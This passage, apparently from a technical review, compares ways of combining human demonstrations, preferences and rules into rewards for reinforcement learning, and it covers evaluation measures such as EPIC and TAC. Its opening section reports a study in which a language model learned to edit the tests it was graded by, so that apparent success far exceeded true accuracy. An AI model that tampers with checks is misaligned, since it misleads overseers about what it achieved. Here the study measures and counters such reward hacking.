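With the test result alone, the difference between apparent and true success was above 96 percentage points at all three strengths of KL penalty, one of which was zero. With the mixed reward, the difference was 1 point, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Training on the discriminator alone produced little tampering but hardly improved accuracy. The combination worked because the two rewards had different errors. Running the returned tests can't reveal that they were edited, but edited tests look unlike most of the demonstrations. The model did begin to tamper around step 30, but the rate then fell back.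 Damani and colleagues think the discriminator had learned to recognise the edited files by then.

Multiplying the signals worked better than adding them. Suppose D is 0.02 for a tampered answer and 0.6 for an honest one, and the model solves 20% of puzzles honestly.

| Combination | Tampering | Honest attempts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| g + D | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| g · D | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Tampering earns more reward than honest attempts when the signals are added, but less when they are multiplied, even though most honest attempts fail. On a bug-fixing task without this loophole, Damani and colleagues found little difference between adding and multiplying the signals.

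This result comes from one small model on a task designed to be easy to cheat, and the discriminator could easily recognise the cheating. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent hacking. It relies on demonstrations that mostly show the intended behaviour. If most of the demonstrations had included tampering with the tests, both signals would have rewarded tampering, and so would their product.

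## Does a combined reward follow human intent better?

Damani and colleagues could count how often their model cheated because they could check it against the original tests. No such tests exist for human intent, so researchers use proxy measures. The same reward can look good by one proxy and bad by another.

### Agreement, progress, success and human judgement

The easiest check is to keep some human comparisons out of training and count how often the reward gives the preferred clip the higher total. These clips usually come from the same pool as the training clips, so the count is weak evidence of how well the reward handles behaviour that the agent discovers later. It also can't detect what the raters missed. For example, a reward could match the raters' choices on every clip and still favour the cart's route E, which passes a person whom no sensor recorded.

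In robotics, researchers often check whether the reward rises as a demonstration advances, as Ni and colleagues did for CoRe. A reward that tracked only elapsed time would also pass this test. Liang and colleagues therefore collected real videos of four situations in which elapsed time is a poor guide to progress. The robot moves without any effect, breaks a task condition such as the right destination, achieves something and then loses it, or works where the camera can't see the decisive moment. The best of the 27 evaluators they tested ranked whole attempts well enough to filter data, but none gave any signal when the decisive view was missing. One that filtered finished attempts well was the worst at detecting lost progress.

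Most studies train an agent on the reward and measure how often it succeeds. Wang, Ou and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that this confuses the quality of the reward with that of the training, because unstable training can make a good reward look bad. A success rate also covers only the situations in the test. With equal weights, the sum of the cart's three signals picks route D, and the cart passes the test. If somebody blocks both wide routes, only A and C remain, with totals of 2 and −11, so the cart takes A and brushes past the person.

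Asking people to judge the trained agent is the closest way to measure whether it follows human intent, because judges can object to behavior that the reward doesn't account for. However, they usually see a video rather than the consequences of the agent's behavior, and they may overlook the same things as the raters who supplied the labels. Their scores also tend to be relative to the other agents in the comparison, so they are hard to compare across studies.

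### Distance from a known true reward

If the true reward is known, as in a simulation, a program can compare another reward with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure for this called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It ignores two differences that never change the best policy, namely scale and potential-based shaping. Its first step removes the shaping from each reward R:

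C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If R consists only of a shaping bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), everything cancels and C is zero. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two results over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

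The distance is 0 between two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards, and 1 between exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where the agent has to get around a wall. One of the rewards they tested, Mirage, was designed to mislead. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one, measured on the behaviour of a random agent and on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The last column shows the true return of a new agent trained on each reward.

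| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, mixed behaviour | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Preference model | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL (imitation) | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On random behaviour, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the preference model does, because a random agent seldom reaches the spot where Mirage is misleading, but the mixture reveals this flaw. An agent in training will search for such spots, so the choice of sample matters a great deal.

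A program with access to the true reward supplied the preference model's labels, so the model's low distance isn't evidence of how it would do with labels from people. As in Atari, the agent that trained alongside the imitation reward did well, at −5.4, but the finished reward failed to train a new agent.

EPIC's main limitation is that it needs the true reward, which doesn't exist in usable form outside benchmarks. Without one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Afrin and Shihab's result on shared errors is a reason for caution, because rewards with the same flaw also form a group.

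EPIC's guarantee is also weak. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much return the best policy for one can lose under the other, but at γ = 0.99 the limit is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the size of the reward. *STARC* (2023) proves that, for any measure of EPIC's type, a small distance need not imply a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Computing EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes exact computation as feasible only in small environments.

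### Comparing rankings instead

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of some trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) compares this ranking with the one that the reward's returns produce:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

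Suppose people rank the cart's four routes, from best to worst, as D, B, C (standing still) and A (brushing past someone), which gives six pairs of routes.

| Reward | Its ranking | Same | Opposite | Tied | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A, D, B, C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference model | C, then B and D, then A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Demonstration reward | B, A, D, C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with equal weights | D, B, A, C | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
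| Rule + 5 × preference | D, B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rewards both send the cart along D, so a success rate would not distinguish them. TAC does, because only the last one makes the cart stand still when both wide routes are blocked. But TAC counts every pair equally, so a reward that ranked the routes B, D, C, A would also score 0.67, even though it would send the cart along the wrong route when nothing is blocked.

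People can also rank gambles. Muslimani and colleagues describe a driving reward with a return of 10 for a good trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, and that one disagreement in six pairs again gives 0.67.

Shaping doesn't affect TAC as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. But the person has to see varied behaviour, or the ranking won't reveal faults elsewhere. In the grid world with food and water, the TAC from 12 trajectories correlated highly with the TAC from 1,200.

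Wang and colleagues object that pairwise measures may not distinguish an excellent reward from a fairly good one. They instead use preferred trajectories to construct a series of policies, each better than the last and ending with the expert's, and check whether the reward ranks them in the same order. This gives finer distinctions, but it assumes that the expert's policy is optimal, so it can't credit a reward for ranking the cart's route D above the expert's route B.

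### Tuning rewards with TAC

In the 2025 paper's first user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished rewards for the food-and-water world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when they could see each reward's TAC. The "expert" ranking came from the task's score, so the study showed that people could match a reward to a programmed criterion.

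In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners, all with advanced degrees, a harder and more realistic task. They had to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft should land between two flags. One of the authors acted as the domain expert and chose the better clip in 148 pairs, 15 of which the participants could watch. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Six also saw the TAC, which was updated after every change to the weights.

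This combines two sources, since a designer chooses the features and human comparisons help set the weights. The team then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad. The table includes weights that a program learned from the 148 comparisons, using two different losses.

| Reward | Landings on the pad | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners without TAC | 20% | 20 |
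| Practitioners with TAC | 63% | 18 |
| Learned with cross-entropy loss | 50% | 17 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC loss | 70% | 12 |
| Simulator's own reward | 100% | 0 |

Participants with TAC did significantly better than those without it and reported about 30% less mental workload. However, the groups were tiny. A mean of 20% with a standard error of 20 among five people implies that one person's reward worked nearly always and the other four almost never. TAC also saved little work, since participants made 44 adjustments each with it and 50 without it.

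The control group could, in principle, have calculated the TAC from the returns on their screens, but a single summary number apparently made the expert's comparisons easier to use. No combined reward in this test matched the simulator's existing hand-designed one.

### Soft-TAC as a training loss

TAC only counts pairs, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives training no direction. Muslimani and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve:

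loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how steep the curve is. With large α, the average approaches the TAC.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. Suppose the reward puts the rejected clip 4 points ahead, with α = 1. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Under Soft-TAC it is 0.001, so the label has almost no effect on training. When the two clips have equal rewards, the magnitude is 0.5 under cross-entropy and 1 under Soft-TAC.

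This helps if the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, random label errors don't change which reward is best, as long as fewer than half of the labels for any pair are wrong. The proof doesn't cover a bias that most raters share. But a correct label can lose its influence too. If the cart's reward scores a near miss 4 points above a clear pass, a label that ranks the clear pass higher has almost no effect, even though it is the one the designer needs.

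Muslimani and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on ratings from six or seven people in two standard robot simulations. Soft-TAC did about as well as cross-entropy on Hopper, with a return of 1,011 against 991, and somewhat better on Reacher, though not significantly. Agents trained on Hopper's true reward reached 2,540, so even with thousands of comparisons derived from each person's ratings, the learned rewards led to less than half that return. The gap may partly reflect raters wanting something different from what the benchmark measures.

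The clearest gains came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The team kept most of the hand-designed reward and learned only the weights that mattered for a driving style. For fast driving, they learned only the weight on progress along the track, which was 1.0 in the original reward. Cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5, and Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0.

| Progress weight from | Average lap | Incomplete laps, of 552 cars |
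|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Training with cross-entropy stalled because some pairs consistently contradicted the others, and their strong influence cancelled out the rest. For races against 19 opponents, the team learned the reward weights for overtaking and collisions. The "timid" reward from Soft-TAC led to fewer collisions than the original reward. The "aggressive" one led to more collisions and more driving off the track, but did not significantly increase overtaking attempts or improve final position.

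Lap times determined the 1,429 labels for speed, and measures such as collisions determined the 118 labels for style, so no person judged the driving. The evaluation, which used the same kinds of measures, shows that comparisons can correct a weight in a hand-designed reward. This is useful, but a program could already compute the criterion.

### Agents judged by people in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT contests supplied no reward. Teams had to build agents from short descriptions of four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and photograph it, pen up two animals beside a village house, and build a house in the local style. As Shah, Wang and colleagues describe in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people watched videos of two agents at the same task and chose which had done better. A rating system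 similar to the one used in chess turned their choices into scores.

The winning team in 2021, KAIROS, tested its own design in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021). Its hybrid agent learned to walk around by imitating recorded players. A classifier trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images recognised things like caves and animals. A hand-written program then decided when to walk and when to run a scripted routine, such as building a pen.

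Seven judges made 268 comparisons between this agent, two alternatives and recorded human players. The table gives the ratings for which agent best completed the task.

| Task | Imitation only | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
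| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The hybrid's overall lead over the engineered agent is smaller than the uncertainty in either rating, and it trailed on the house task. Both agents used the learned classifier and differed only in that the engineered agent walked at random instead of imitating people, so the comparison isolates what learned navigation added. Both rated well above pure imitation overall. The judges even found pure imitation the least human-like of the three, which Goecks and colleagues attribute to its lack of a scripted routine for getting out of water.

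This design combined controllers, not rewards. A single module was in control at any moment, and no agent was trained on a summed reward that it could exploit. The result supports using several kinds of human knowledge, but provides little evidence about whether their rewards should be merged.

Two other entries are more relevant to that question. NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues, using demonstrations and a preference model. Short of time, the team generated the preferences automatically, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation alone. The model may have learned only to recognise who was playing and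 how late it was in the attempt. The team expected real human labels to work better.

The following year, KAIROS used real labels, training a new method on imitation and on a reward learned from people's comparisons at the same time. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that it came ninth, with an average score of −0.36. The organisers' baseline, which only imitated the demonstrations, scored −0.32. The combined method did slightly better than the baseline on two tasks and worse on the other two. A mixture of scripts and learned modules won again, with 0.73, while two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43.

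In this contest entry, some people supplied the preferences and others judged the outcome, and adding a second source brought no visible benefit. A single entry is weak evidence about combined rewards, however. Training also had to fit into four days, and the organisers did not test the method without its preference part.

### The studies side by side

The next table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. When a study reports many results, the fourth column gives a typical or clear one.

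| Study | Sources combined | Labels from | Result against a single source | Where combining hurt or didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Demonstrations, preferences | Program; contractors in some runs | Q*bert score 14,000, against 5,800 for preferences | Enduro, Breakout and Seaquest |
| Cao and colleagues | Rule or demonstrations, preferences | Program | Button task 97% with a rule, against 59% for preferences | Button task 46% with an imitation prior |
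| Ni and colleagues | Rule, preferences | Vision-language model | 3 to 44 points above the better part on five tasks | None of the five |
| Brown and colleagues | Demonstrations, preferences | Program | Ahead of both parts on two of four tasks | Behind demonstrations on the other two |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations, preferences | Existing dialogue data | 1.17, against 0.71 for the usual two-step use of both | Reward model's chat and safety accuracy |
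| Tao and colleagues | Answer check, learned correctness score | Known answers | 1.7 to 9.2 points above the better part | A few individual tests |
| Damani and colleagues | Test result, demonstrations | Language model | About 60% true accuracy, against little over 20% | None on the main task |
| Jiang and colleagues | Proxy reward, corrections | Mostly a trained agent | Boxing score 62, against 25 for corrections | Alien, no gain |
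| Muslimani and colleagues (Lunar Lander) | Designed features, preferences | One author | 70% landings, against 20% for weights tuned without TAC | Simulator's own reward reached 100% |
| Milani and colleagues (KAIROS) | Demonstrations, preferences | People | −0.36, against −0.32 for imitation | Two of four tasks |

Ibarz, Brown and Jiang measured success by a game score or a simulator's reward, while Cao, Ni and Muslimani measured task completion. Tao and Damani checked whether answers or programs were correct, and Li used a separate reward model. People judged the finished agents only in the last row.

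Combining rewards usually helped, most of all where one source had an obvious weakness. Preferences alone made no progress in games where a beginner never scores, and rewarding a program's test result alone encouraged tampering. Adding a source hurt when that source was poor for the task, such as demonstrations from a weak Enduro player or a frozen imitation reward, and helped little when one source was already good.

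Few of these comparisons hold human effort equal. Cao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of labels, but the combined method also needed a written rule. In the Atari study, demonstrations added 12 to 84 minutes of play to about nine hours of labelling. That is at most a sixth more work, which can't explain why agents began to make progress in Montezuma's Revenge. KAIROS had up to ten hours of human feedback available that the baseline didn't use, which makes KAIROS's result look worse.

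Brown and colleagues tried to equalise the two kinds of feedback by counting one demonstration as 64 comparisons on Half Cheetah. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 64 comparisons would take three to five minutes. That may be a fair equivalent for a demonstration that a person can easily give, but few people could make a two-legged simulated cheetah run at all.

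Some baselines already use more than one source. The usual procedure in Li and colleagues' study also uses demonstrations and preferences, so the gain comes from combining them better. In CoRe, preference labels had already helped choose the rule in the "rule alone" condition, so the table may understate their contribution.

### Using all three sources

Every row in the table combines two kinds of signal. To test whether a third is worth adding, an experimenter would need to compare seven rewards (three from single sources, three from pairs and one from all three), each built with the same total hours of human work. Otherwise, a gain from adding the third source might be due to the extra work.

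Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reward repair is close to part of this design, because its traffic and insulin tasks used a rule, comparisons and demonstrations. However, the demonstrations were not part of the reward. Removing the reference policy, and with it the demonstrations, affected the results for insulin but not for traffic.

DeepSeek-R1 also drew on all three sources, but we can't tell from its scores at each stage how much each source contributed. In the cart example, leaving out the demonstration reward made the combined reward more robust, so adding a third source doesn't always help.

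### Scripted teachers and benchmark scores

A scripted teacher computes its labels from the same function later used to evaluate the agent. That function fully specifies the intent, so enough comparisons could in principle recover all of it. In the studies by Cao and by Brown, the demonstrations also came from agents trained on that function. The sources therefore reflected the same goal, which is when combining them is safest, and a conflict like Alice's between toast and cake could not arise.

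Some of the bias favours using preferences alone, because a scripted teacher makes no mistakes from fatigue and can use information that a person can't see. Cao and colleagues' test with flipped labels suggests that a second source may help more when preferences come from fallible people than when they come from a perfect program, as long as its errors are different from theirs.

Experiments with human feedback don't settle whether a combined reward follows human intent better. Human labels had mixed effects in the Atari study, human corrections helped Jiang and colleagues' agent in Pong, and human comparisons brought no visible improvement to KAIROS in Minecraft. The tasks and methods differ too much to tell whether the labels, the algorithm or the difficulty of the task explains the different results.

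The second objection is that a combined reward can raise a score by following the benchmark more closely, without getting closer to what people want. Ni and colleagues' robot may have counted as successful when it drove the nail with the hammer's handle. Liang and colleagues cite tests on a real robot in which learned rewards gave too much reward to unsafe or only superficially correct behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

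This objection is weaker when the task can be specified almost completely. The answer to a mathematics problem is mostly right or wrong, so HERO's gains probably do reflect what its users want, at least in the answer itself. The objection is much stronger for a robot working near people or an assistant giving advice, where manner and side effects matter.

Human judgement has its own problems, as the waterfall task shows. The judges rated the hybrid agent better than the human players at making a beautiful waterfall, and much faster, partly because the people spent longer looking for the best spot. The recorded players also weren't guaranteed to complete the task. Collecting these judgements also takes a lot of work. Shah and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking of 11 entries, and they still thought a second round might reorder the top three.
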